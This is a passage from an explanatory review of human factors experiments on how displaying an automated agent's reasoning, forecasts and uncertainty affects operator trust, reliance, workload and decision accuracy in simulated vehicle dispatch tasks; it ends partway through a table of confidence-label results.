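# AI transparency, trust and performance in human–machine teams: evidence from vehicle dispatch, aviation and credit

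## What do transparency, trust and performance mean in these experiments?

A human–machine team consists of a person and a software system that work on the same task. Usually the software, or *agent*, recommends a course of action and the person, or *operator*, makes the final decision, such as which unmanned vehicles to send to a search area, where to land an aircraft in an emergency, or whether to grant a loan. Older studies call the agent automation or a decision aid. The screen's designer can show the operator only the recommendation, or add the agent's reasoning, its forecast of the outcome and the uncertainty in that forecast. The more of this information the screen shows, the more *transparent* the agent is.

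Many designers expect transparency to raise the operator's trust in the agent and the quality of the team's decisions. Experimenters have tested that expectation in simulated vehicle control, aviation and lending, and Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller have reviewed research on it.

People can rely too much on automation or reject automation that would have helped them. The usual terms for these failures, *misuse* and *disuse* respectively, come from Parasuraman and Riley. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives cases of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which limited what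 the controllers could contribute.

Showing the agent's reasoning might reduce both misuse and disuse, because the operator often knows things that the agent does not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator has read an intelligence report that the agent cannot access, and knows that one of the constraints no longer matters. The operator can tell the agent to drop that constraint if the screen lists all three, but may never notice that a better plan exists if the screen shows only the finished plan.

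### What the operator sees

Most of the vehicle experiments take their definition of transparency from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as how well the interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, instead describes transparency as the operator's awareness of those things. The interface definition is safer for experiments because a researcher can set what the screen shows, whereas the operator's understanding is a result, and a very full screen can fail to improve it.

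Chen and her co-authors sort the contents of the screen into three levels in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The model draws on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. Each level corresponds to one of these steps. Level 1 gives the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 gives the reasoning behind the proposal, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 gives the predicted outcome, with the likelihood of success or failure.

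Bhaskara describes a recommendation from a dispatch experiment by Stowers and colleagues that illustrates the levels. The operator has to organise a search for a man on and around a military base, and the agent recommends Plan A over Plan B.

| Layer | What it adds | Plan A on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The plan | Send Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, and Panther, which travels by road |
| Level 2 | The reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft; Panther can avoid pedestrians; both suit a search in poor visibility |
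| Level 3 | The predicted outcome | Hawk should arrive first; Panther should make good time on the base road |
| U | The uncertainty | The length of the search is unknown; the agent has assumed a quick find |

At Level 2 the operators also saw how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The last row, U, covers uncertainty, which the original model includes in Level 3. Some experiments follow that model. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), the first of the dispatch studies, combines projection and uncertainty in a single top layer, where an operator might read that fog could affect a vehicle's speed by an unknown amount. Stowers and colleagues separated the two, so their results can show whether displaying uncertainty has an effect by itself.

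This information can be shown graphically instead of in text. Chen and colleagues discuss a proposal to draw vehicles as icons of different sizes and opacity. The vehicle that could reach the target soonest has the largest icon, and a vehicle that lacks the right equipment looks faint. An operator can then see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

Uncertainty is harder to display because people read probabilities badly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change looks enormous when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using ranges or graphics instead of single numbers, though they concede that the literature is far from clear about which format is best. So when an uncertainty layer doesn't help in an experiment, the reason may be its format rather than the disclosure of uncertainty itself.

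An *explanation*, meaning a statement of why the agent made a particular recommendation, is a form of transparency at Level 2. This form dominates research on credit decisions, where the agent is often a statistical model too complex for anyone to follow directly. Engineers have built many methods for explaining such models but have seldom tested them on people. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) cites findings that fewer than 1% of studies in explainable AI involve users.

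The SAT model covers only what the operator learns about the agent. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) had already proposed a broader scheme in two parts. One part, robot-to-human transparency, is information about the machine's purpose, its current task and progress, its way of analysing data, and its picture of its surroundings. If a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time, a supervisor who can see that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, while one who thinks it is returning to base will suspect a fault.

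Lyons uses "robot-of-human transparency" for what the machine conveys about the person. This includes which tasks fall to the human and which to the robot, as well as the person's condition. Lyons gives the example of a car that detects fatigue in its driver and issues a warning or takes control. The 2018 paper on the SAT model also moved in this direction and added a two-way exchange, in which the agent also receives the human's goals and reasoning. The experiments on dispatch, landing sites and credit mainly vary robot-to-human transparency.

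The word "transparent" can mislead because in computing it often means invisible. A surgeon or bomb-disposal technician who works through a remote robot may want to forget that the robot is there, and engineers pursue this with fast connections and immersive displays. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this "seeing-through" transparency. They contrast it with the opposite aim, "seeing-into" transparency, where the display shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Research on trust in recommendations concerns seeing-into transparency.

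### Trust, reliance and the quality of decisions

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, which experimenters measure by counting how often the operator follows or overrides the agent's advice.

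Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the agent shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. Alarcon and Capiola make the same distinction in their model for modern AI systems, and add that trust is only one of several attitudes that can drive behaviour. Inferring reliance from a questionnaire score, or trust from a record of accepted recommendations, therefore rests on weak evidence.

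Terminology varies between studies. Some researchers use "demonstrated trust" to mean that people took the advice, which is reliance. In research on alarms, to *comply* is to act when the alarm sounds, and to *rely* is to take no precautions while it is silent. This distinction is of little use when the agent makes a recommendation every time, and most studies of advice use "reliance" for any case in which the operator follows the agent.

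Measuring reliance still doesn't show whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people can agree with an AI's correct and incorrect suggestions alike, so counting agreements cannot distinguish sound use from blind use. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to know the right answer in every case. In most of these experiments, *performance* means the share of final decisions that match the right answer, sometimes together with the time the operator took.

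Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method for scoring how well people pick out a signal from noise, to classify each decision once the right answer is known. Accepting the agent's advice when it is right is a *correct acceptance*, which some papers call proper use or a hit. Overriding the advice when it is wrong is a *correct rejection*. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, and overriding right advice is disuse. Chen and colleagues also include cases where the operator sees that the agent is wrong but replaces its plan with another bad one. This cannot happen when the operator chooses between two plans and one of them is right, which is one reason experimenters like the two-plan format.

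Take eight such choices in which the agent recommends the right plan five times and the wrong plan three times.

| Operator | Correct acceptances (out of 5) | Correct rejections (out of 3) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 5 | 0 | 5 of 8 |
| Accepts all the right ones and catches two of the errors | 5 | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Overrides three times but catches only one error | 3 | 1 | 4 of 8 |

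The operator in the first row adds nothing, since the agent alone would also have scored five. With the second operator, the team does better than the agent alone. The third operator overrides the agent exactly as often as it errs, but at the wrong times, and so does worse than an operator who accepted every recommendation without looking.

The third row concerns *calibration*, the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse. The third operator follows the agent in five cases out of eight, and the agent is right equally often, so on average the operator looks perfectly calibrated. But the operator's trust lacks *specificity*, which Lee and See also ask for and which means that trust follows the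 agent's capability across functions and over time. Transparency could plausibly help, since the agent's reasons and forecasts differ from case to case, unlike its general reputation for reliability.

The total score can hide over-reliance. If the agent were right in seven cases out of eight, an operator who accepted all its advice would also score seven, and nobody would notice the over-reliance until the agent failed at something important. Correct acceptances and correct rejections therefore need separate figures. Even these leave some ambiguity, because an operator who becomes more willing to accept all advice will make more correct acceptances and fewer correct rejections without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

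The popular claim predicts that transparency will bring both more trust and better decisions, but these predictions conflict when the agent is unreliable, because an operator who sees more of its reasoning ought to trust it less. Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", and they predict low trust in unreliable automation, moderate trust in somewhat reliable automation and high trust only in perfectly reliable automation. Yet Bhaskara's summary of the same model three years later includes higher subjective trust among the expected benefits, alongside better calibration. A rise in trust is desirable only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it, and a questionnaire alone cannot show whether it is.

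### The usual experiment

In a typical dispatch experiment, the participant sits at a simulated control station and receives a mission, some messages about conditions in the field, and two plans. Bhaskara reports that in the studies by Mercado and by Stowers, only two of the four messages before each mission were relevant to the task. The agent recommends one plan, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other. The experimenter sets the agent to be wrong on some missions and repeats the procedure with different amounts of information on the screen.

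Besides trust and accuracy, most experimenters track *workload*, the mental effort the task demands. They use questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, eye tracking, or performance on a second task that competes for attention. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency because there is more to read. van de Merwe and colleagues point out that it could also fall, since operators do not have to remember or work out what they can look up on the display. Which effect is larger probably depends as much on the screen's layout as on the amount of information.

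All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues collected compared less transparent with more transparent displays along a single scale, so a screen that shows Level 3 normally shows Levels 1 and 2 as well. The SAT model does not require this, because its levels are separate kinds of information. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might do well with the plan (Level 1) and its predicted outcome (Level 3), without the reasons (Level 2). A cumulative experiment cannot test that suggestion. If decisions improve when Level 3 is added to the other two, the predicted outcome may have helped on its own or only in combination with the reasons.

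Many of the experiments also have a *within-subjects* design, in which every participant uses every version of the display. In the 2018 paper on the SAT model, one study of a robotic supply carrier that accompanies infantry had each participant perform the mission with four displays: Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three with uncertainty. Each person's results are compared with their own results on the other displays, so differences in skill or in general readiness to trust machines do not distort the comparison, and fewer participants are needed. The drawback is that a participant who has seen the agent's reasons in one round may guess at them in the next, when the screen leaves them out. The experimenters varied the order of the displays between participants, which spreads the effects of practice across the conditions but does not remove them.

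Labels such as "high transparency" mean different things in different studies. In the infantry study, the third display added predicted outcomes. In a pair of convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues, the middle condition gave a reason for a change of route, such as dense fog ahead, and the "high" condition added only the age of the report. If a fog report was an hour old, the fog might have lifted, so the added information could leave an operator less sure of what to do.

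## Did the first vehicle-dispatch experiments find better decisions and more trust?

The dispatch experiments grew out of IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), a US Department of Defense project. A "UxV" is an unmanned vehicle of any kind, and the project aimed to let one person defend a coastal base with a mix of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes how the operator and the agent divide the work. Planning starts from a "play", a template for a type of mission. The agent chooses the vehicles and sensors and plans the routes, and the operator can adjust the result or choose a different option.

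"Dispatch" here therefore means simulated military missions, not robotaxi dispatch. The missions involve very different kinds of vehicles and no passengers, and none of these experiments used real vehicles.

### The two-plan task

For the experiments, the researchers built a simplified version of the system with a simulated agent, and college students acted as operators. Each student supervised six vehicles, two each for air, land and sea. Before each mission, the student watched the vehicles' positions and status and read four messages, which could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or notes on what the commander wanted. The student then received the mission, such as responding to an unknown craft near the shore. The agent proposed Plan A, its first choice, and Plan B, its fallback, and the student chose between them by weighing the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities.

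Plan B was the right answer in three of every eight missions. In those missions, the agent was working properly but lacked a piece of information that the student had in the messages, such as a change in the commander's intent or a new intelligence report.

Transparency is well suited to catching this kind of error. In the earlier example of the outdated constraint, a student who sees the agent's reasons can spot the one that a new message has made obsolete. The reasons would help much less if the agent had misread data that the operator could not check. This explanation of how the display helps is also an inference because, as Bhaskara points out, the dispatch experiments did not measure whether operators came to understand the agent better.

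The participants were students, but according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the IMPACT interfaces are meant for trained military personnel, who can revise the constraints the agent works with and ask for more of its rationale. The students could only pick A or B. Relying on participants without expertise is a common weakness of the field. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 experiments they reviewed did so, typically using students or local residents who took part for money or course credit. Trained operators might need the agent's reasons less, because they can already recognize an unsuitable plan from experience, or they might make better use of those reasons.

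### The first experiment

Mercado and colleagues compared three displays, and every student completed eight missions with each. The first, Level 1, showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons in a text box and a pie chart, where the size and colour of each wedge stood for a factor such as speed or coverage. The third added projected outcomes and uncertainty. To show uncertainty, it made a wedge or vehicle icon see-through and stated what was unknown in a line of text.

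Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the gain from each step, which together imply the rates for Level 1. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates and the five right and three wrong recommendations in each block.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
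| Level 1 (plan) | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% | about 64% |
| Levels 1 and 2 (adds reasons) | 87% | 67% | about 80% | about 67% |
| Levels 1 to 3 (adds forecasts and uncertainty) | 89% | 81% | about 86% | about 63% |

The agent alone would have been right in 62.5% of missions. The students improved on that by about 6 percentage points when the screen showed only the plan, and by more than 23 points with the full display.

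The last column shows that the students were about equally willing to follow the agent on every display, with overall reliance close to two thirds. Correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose, so the students got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

Adding reasons raised correct acceptances by 11 percentage points and correct rejections by 12. Adding forecasts and uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14 points but correct acceptances by only 2, which was not statistically significant. Bhaskara concludes that reasons are enough to get people to accept good advice, while showing uncertainty prompts them to question bad advice. That may be right, but the third display added forecasts at the same time, so they may explain some or all of the gain in correct rejections. Correct acceptances also had less room to rise because they were already at 87%.

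Performance on this task clearly improved in the first experiment. The comparison was within each student, and the improvement was large and appeared in both kinds of decision.

The extra information did not measurably affect response times or workload, which the researchers assessed with the NASA questionnaire and several eye-tracking measures. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues on automated target classification with a different result. In that experiment, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved both trust and accuracy but slowed decisions and raised workload. Students also rated the dispatch interface on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". Both fuller displays scored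 higher than the plan alone, with no difference between the two.

### Which step raised trust?

Mercado and colleagues measured trust with a modified version of a standard questionnaire, on which people rate 16 items from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The modified version asks separately about four functions of the agent: gathering information, analysing and displaying it, suggesting or making decisions, and carrying out actions. The researchers analysed only the ratings for the second and third functions, because the other two did not apply to their agent.

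Trust in the agent's decisions rose, but trust in its analysis of information did not differ between displays. The researchers had expected no difference in the latter, since the supporting information on the screen was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong.

Accounts conflict over which step raised trust, even within Bhaskara's review. In the detailed results, trust in the agent's decisions is higher with the full display than with the plan alone, and trust with the middle display does not differ significantly from either. In the summary, Bhaskara attributes the gain only to the last step, which added uncertainty to the display. If the detailed results are right, trust rose over the two steps together, but neither step had a demonstrable effect by itself.

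The trust result is also weaker than the accuracy result because of the experiment's design. For accuracy, the researchers compared each student with themselves. They analysed trust only after the first block of missions, when each student had used just one of the three displays, so they were comparing different groups of students. Some groups may simply have contained more people inclined to trust machines.

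It is unclear whether the students should have trusted the agent more. It was right in five missions out of eight on every display, so a student whose trust followed the agent's reliability would have given it the same score each time. Chen and her co-authors defend the higher trust in the 2018 paper by suggesting that an agent that shows when it is unsure may earn trust in its ability to identify its own limits. That kind of trust would be sensible, but it would probably have shown up at least partly on the scale for analysing and displaying information, where scores did not change.

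### The follow-up with 53 students

Stowers, Chen and colleagues then changed the interface and separated uncertainty from forecasts. They took the agent's information off the map and put most of it in a panel below, where text and a sliding scale showed how well each plan was expected to do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The first display gave the plan with reasons, the second added forecasts, and the third also added uncertainty.

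The 2018 paper describes the study as a replication of the first experiment, but none of these displays showed the plan alone (Level 1), so the study could not repeat the comparison between having reasons and having none. It tested only whether operators who already had the reasons benefited from more information.

The first experiments found both better decisions and more trust. In a paper for NATO, Stowers, Chen and colleagues report that the display affected the total number of correct decisions, with F(2,104) = 10.31 and a partial eta squared of .17. The F statistic compares the variation between displays with the variation left after removing stable differences in skill between students. The numbers in brackets reflect the three displays and the 53 students. If the displays made no difference, an F this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The partial eta squared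 means that the display accounted for about 17% of the variation that remained after removing those differences between students.

This F value covers all three displays at once, so it does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues conclude that uncertainty improved performance overall. They report that the gain was clearest in correct rejections and that correct acceptances followed the same trend. The last step in the first experiment showed the same pattern. Bhaskara is more cautious about correct acceptances. They were lowest with reasons alone and highest with the full display, but the account Bhaskara reviewed lacked the statistics needed to tell whether the displays really differed.

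Adding information to the screen again showed no effect on workload, but responses were a few seconds slower, unlike in the first experiment. The 2018 paper suggests that the students spent the time reading and processing the extra information. The new layout may also have contributed, because it moved most of that information away from the map. A few seconds matter little in planning a search but could matter a great deal when a boat is approaching.

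Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, report the same combination of better decisions, no significant rise in perceived workload and slower responses. However, their first display gives only basic information, the second adds reasoning and the third adds uncertainty, which does not match the conditions of the 53-student study. The article either covers a different comparison or describes the displays differently, so it would be unsafe to count it as an independent replication.

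### Better decisions with a less popular display

In the follow-up, trust rose in only some of the comparisons, and the team reported different ones in its summaries. The 2018 paper reports that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information increased with transparency. Barnes and colleagues write that the trust scales showed no significant improvement when the students saw information about uncertainty. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarise two of the laboratory's studies in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*. They found that transparency raised trust "but only to a degree", with no further increase once they added information about uncertainty.

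These statements are compatible if forecasts raised trust and uncertainty added little. Trust in the agent's ability to suggest decisions was highest with the display that had forecasts but no uncertainty, while accuracy was highest with the display that had both. This makes it less likely that uncertainty raised trust in the first experiment. The forecasts in the same layer explain the increase at least as well.

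The two experiments also found gains in different kinds of trust. In the first, trust in the agent's decisions rose but trust in its analysis did not. For the follow-up, the 2018 paper highlights a gain in trust in the analysis. The follow-up used different methods, tracking trust over successive blocks and adjusting for the students' existing attitudes to automation. Still, a gain that appears on one scale in an experiment and on another in its replication is weak evidence that transparency raises trust in general.

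Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016) report in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* that usability appeared to decrease when the interface showed uncertainty, even as performance and the operators' use of key parts of the interface increased. Bhaskara notes that the display with forecasts had the highest usability score and the display with uncertainty the lowest, though again without a test of significance. If the difference is real, the students made their best decisions with the display they rated least usable, and a designer who chose the display users rated highest would have left out the uncertainty information that went with the most accurate choices.

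Several of the papers report better "trust calibration", a phrase that makes the evidence on trust look stronger than it is. According to the 2018 paper, it means that students in the first experiment complied with the agent when it was correct and rejected its advice when it was incorrect. Those are the acceptance and rejection rates from the table above, which measure reliance and decision quality. Listing "better performance" and "better-calibrated trust" as two findings of that experiment therefore counts one finding twice.

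### Critical and complimentary agents

An agent's tone might affect trust as much as the amount of information it gives. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) tested this in mission planning in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*. They compared an agent that sent critical messages with one that sent complimentary messages, at different levels of transparency, and analysed data from 26 participants.

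Performance did not differ. In the abstract, Wohleber and colleagues write that critical framing improved operators' perception of the agent and their trust in it at every level of transparency, especially when transparency was low. The paper for NATO, however, reports mixed trust results for the study, which support only the weaker conclusion that tone can shift trust on some measures. "Low transparency" is relative here, because this study, like the 53-student one, had no Level 1 condition, so even its least transparent agent gave reasons.

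The study found no difference in performance, but this is weak evidence that tone has no effect on decisions. With 26 people, even a design in which everyone worked with both agents would need a difference of a little over half a standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and would often miss smaller ones. The study is more useful as a warning about questionnaires, because if a change of wording can make people trust an agent more without visibly changing their decisions, a higher trust score is a poor sign that a new display works.

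### Infantry and convoy experiments from the same laboratory

In a related experiment on a robotic supply carrier for infantry, participants watched the robot and its surroundings but had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment tested their trust and understanding but not their decisions. Trust was significantly higher when the display included forecasts than when it showed only the plan, or the plan and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty lowered trust slightly, but not significantly. Participants also predicted the robot's future state better when they saw its forecasts, and adding uncertainty did not improve their predictions further. The trust results are similar to those in the dispatch follow-up, and again suggest that forecasts are the part of the display that people find reassuring.

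The convoy experiments by Wright and colleagues found the opposite. Participants guided a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from command. The agent recommended route changes and was wrong about a third of the time, about as often as the dispatch agent. In the first of two experiments, participants accepted the fewest wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also gave the age of that report, they accepted about as many as when it gave no reason.

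Trust was lowest in the condition with the fewest wrong acceptances. This pattern is faint, because Bhaskara describes it as a slight curve in the data (p = .046) and the three conditions did not differ in the overall test. It still fits the expectation that people will trust an unreliable agent less once they see its reasons. In the first dispatch experiment, however, accuracy and trust rose together, even though the agent was about as unreliable.

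The second convoy experiment gave participants information about both the original and alternative routes, and the benefit of the agent's reasons largely disappeared. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when the agent gave its reasons, though the two groups did not differ in complacent behaviour when it gave none.

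## Do the vehicle-dispatch results hold when reliability, risk and workload change?

The first dispatch experiments all used an agent with a fixed error rate. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia, working with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, have since run a longer series on a similar task. Across the series, they varied the agent's reliability, the consequences of mistakes, the time allowed and the number of other tasks the operator had.

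### An agent whose mistakes are on the map

In the Australian task, an agent called the Recommender proposes one of two unmanned vehicles as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could discover it, and lower scores are better. The screen shows how much each score counts on the current mission, for example 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain, traffic or other conditions on a vehicle's path raise or lower one of its scores. The operator must pick the vehicle that is best overall after those adjustments.

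The map shows everything needed for the right answer, so a careful person could manage without the agent. The Recommender errs by overlooking a condition on the map or miscalculating its effect, but the agent in the American task erred because it lacked a message that the operator had read.

The laboratory uses three main displays. The low-transparency display shows only how the agent weighs the three scores. The medium display adds bar charts of the agent's final scores. The high display adds a symbol for each condition the agent considered, with the number added or subtracted for it. If the agent overlooked the rain, the chart has no rain symbol, and an operator can catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. These displays correspond roughly to Levels 1, 2 and 3 of the SAT model, without the uncertainty layer.

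The researchers also report two statistics from signal detection theory, sensitivity and bias. Both use H, the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the person tells good advice from bad. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is negative when the person leans towards agreeing.

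Three papers contain the most detailed comparisons. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave each participant either the medium or the high display. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had every student use both the low and the high display. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues ran two experiments for *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) and also had every student use both displays.

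| Experiment | Agent right | Displays | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time per correct decision | Workload | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 193 people | 65% or 90% | Medium → high | 88% → 94% | No clear change | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 57.6 → 53.0 (out of 100) | No clear change |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 64 of 131 people | 75% | Low → high | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.9 → 10.7 s | 4.6 → 4.3 (out of 10) | 2.3 → 2.6 |
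| Tatasciore and colleagues, 73 people | 80% | Low → high | 88% → 92% | No clear change | No clear change | No separate figures | No separate figures |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 88 people | 80% | Low → high | Higher | No clear change | Shorter | No clear change | No clear change |

### More good advice accepted, as much bad advice accepted

The fuller display led people to accept more of the right recommendations in all four comparisons, but it did not clearly help them reject more of the wrong ones in any.

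The acceptance and rejection rates of the 64 students in the second row imply that, with the low display, they followed the agent on about 71% of missions and chose the right vehicle on about 82%. With the high display, they followed it on 75% and were right on about 86%. Always following the agent would have been right on 75%.

In 20 training missions with no agent, however, the same students had been right 84% of the time. The advice seems to have added nothing to their accuracy when the screen explained little of it. The students beat their unaided score only when the screen showed the agent's working. Twenty missions is a small baseline, but the students had had more practice by the time they worked with the agent, which should have given the low-transparency display an advantage over that baseline.

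Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe these students as more biased towards agreeing with the agent when they used the high display, because c moved from −0.23 to −0.40. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, because some bias is appropriate when an agent is right three times in four. If accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the best value of c is ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, where p is the agent's reliability. With p = 0.75 and the students' average d′ of 2.18, that is about −0.50, so even with the high display they leaned towards the agent slightly less than they should have. This conclusion reverses if accepting a bad plan is about a quarter more harmful than rejecting a good one, and in military use the difference could easily be larger.

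Correct rejections rose steeply with transparency in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. The kind of error probably explains part of the difference. The American display exposed the agent's outdated assumptions, whereas the Australian students could find the agent's errors on the map whatever else the screen showed, and they already rejected 72% of the bad advice with the low-transparency display. The fullest American display also flagged what was uncertain, while the Recommender's chart doesn't show when a score is wrong.

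Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the laboratory's experiments that compared the high and low displays. On average, the high display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered perceived workload and raised trust, but it did not reliably improve the rejection of bad advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that more transparency lowered both correct rejections and sensitivity in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. The pool evidently leaves out that experiment, since sensitivity rose in all four of the earlier experiments it includes. The omission may reflect a difference in design, but the pooled average still looks better than the laboratory's full record.

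### When the agent is less reliable

People who know that an agent is often wrong may reject its good advice too. Gegoff and colleagues tested whether transparency prevents this. They told some participants that the Recommender was "only reasonably reliable" and set it to give correct advice on 65% of missions. They told the others that it was highly reliable and set it to be correct on 90%.

With the medium-transparency display, people accepted good advice much less often from the 65% reliable agent than from the 90% reliable one (d = 1.06). With the high-transparency display, the difference was not significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects against people underusing a mediocre agent.

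The scoring weakens that conclusion. Participants also had to say whether the information on the screen was accurate, and on some missions the agent made a harmless error but still recommended the right vehicle. Participants who accepted the right plan but missed the harmless error did not get credit for a correct acceptance. The high-transparency display makes such errors easier to spot, so part of the gain may come from participants identifying more errors rather than accepting more good advice. Gegoff and colleagues found the same effects when they repeated the analysis on the 90 missions that were identical for both agents, which rules out differences between the missions as the cause but does not resolve the scoring problem.

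The high display did not reduce misuse. People who had it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable agent, but only 65% of those from the 90% reliable agent. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check less when an agent is usually right, even if the display makes checking easy. The evidence that this problem is specific to the high display is weak, because people with the medium display rejected almost the same share of the 90% reliable agent's wrong recommendations (67%), and each person saw at most 12 errors from that agent in 120 missions.

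Trust followed reliability closely. People rated their trust at 3.14 out of 5 when the agent was right 90% of the time and 2.30 when it was right 65% of the time, and the transparency display made no detectable difference. The link with reliability is good news for designers who want calibrated trust, but the display result does not support the claim that transparency raises trust. In an earlier experiment on a simulated drone swarm, which Gegoff and colleagues summarise, transparency did raise both accuracy and trust, with no sign that the size of the gain depended on whether the agent was right 70% or 90% of the time.

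### When mistakes cost more

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) labelled some missions high-risk and deducted more from participants' cash bonuses for mistakes on them. Participants checked the agent's advice more often on these missions, rejected more of its errors and reported a higher workload.

More transparency reduced how often participants checked the advice and removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk missions. It did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload. Less checking makes sense if the display already shows what a check would reveal. But because accuracy did not improve, this experiment supports transparency at most as a way to save time.

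Tatasciore and colleagues used the same kind of bonus in their experiment with 73 students and found no effect of risk on accuracy or speed. The students could study the map for six seconds before the advice appeared, which may have masked an effect. They also risked only part of a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, so the experiment is a poor model of decisions in which a commander might lose a crew.

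### Less time and more to do

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. Transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings overall, but it did not reduce the loss caused by time pressure. A more transparent display can therefore still help operators who are short of time, but they are unlikely to do as well as operators who have time to read it.

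Transparency had a similar effect when people had competing tasks. In a 2023 experiment by the same laboratory, people chose vehicles while also doing work the agent did not help with. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that more transparency improved sensitivity in that experiment, mainly because people accepted good advice more often. It did not change decision time or workload, or raise trust. Tatasciore and colleagues add that it did not make up for the accuracy people lost to the extra tasks.

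In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy with either display, while the high-transparency display again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

### When the agent displays its confidence

The other 67 students in the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the agent had a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The researchers explained these figures in training, and the labels were accurate.

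The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust compared with no label. The rates that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft give for each label show that the students did use them. The last two columns are calculated from those rates and the agent's reliability under each label.

| Display and label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct | If the student had accepted everything |
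|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, somewhat confident | 85% | 74% | about 81% | 60% |
| Low, highly confident | 89% | 62% | about 86% | 90% |
| High, somewhat confident | 89% | 75% | about 83% | 60% |
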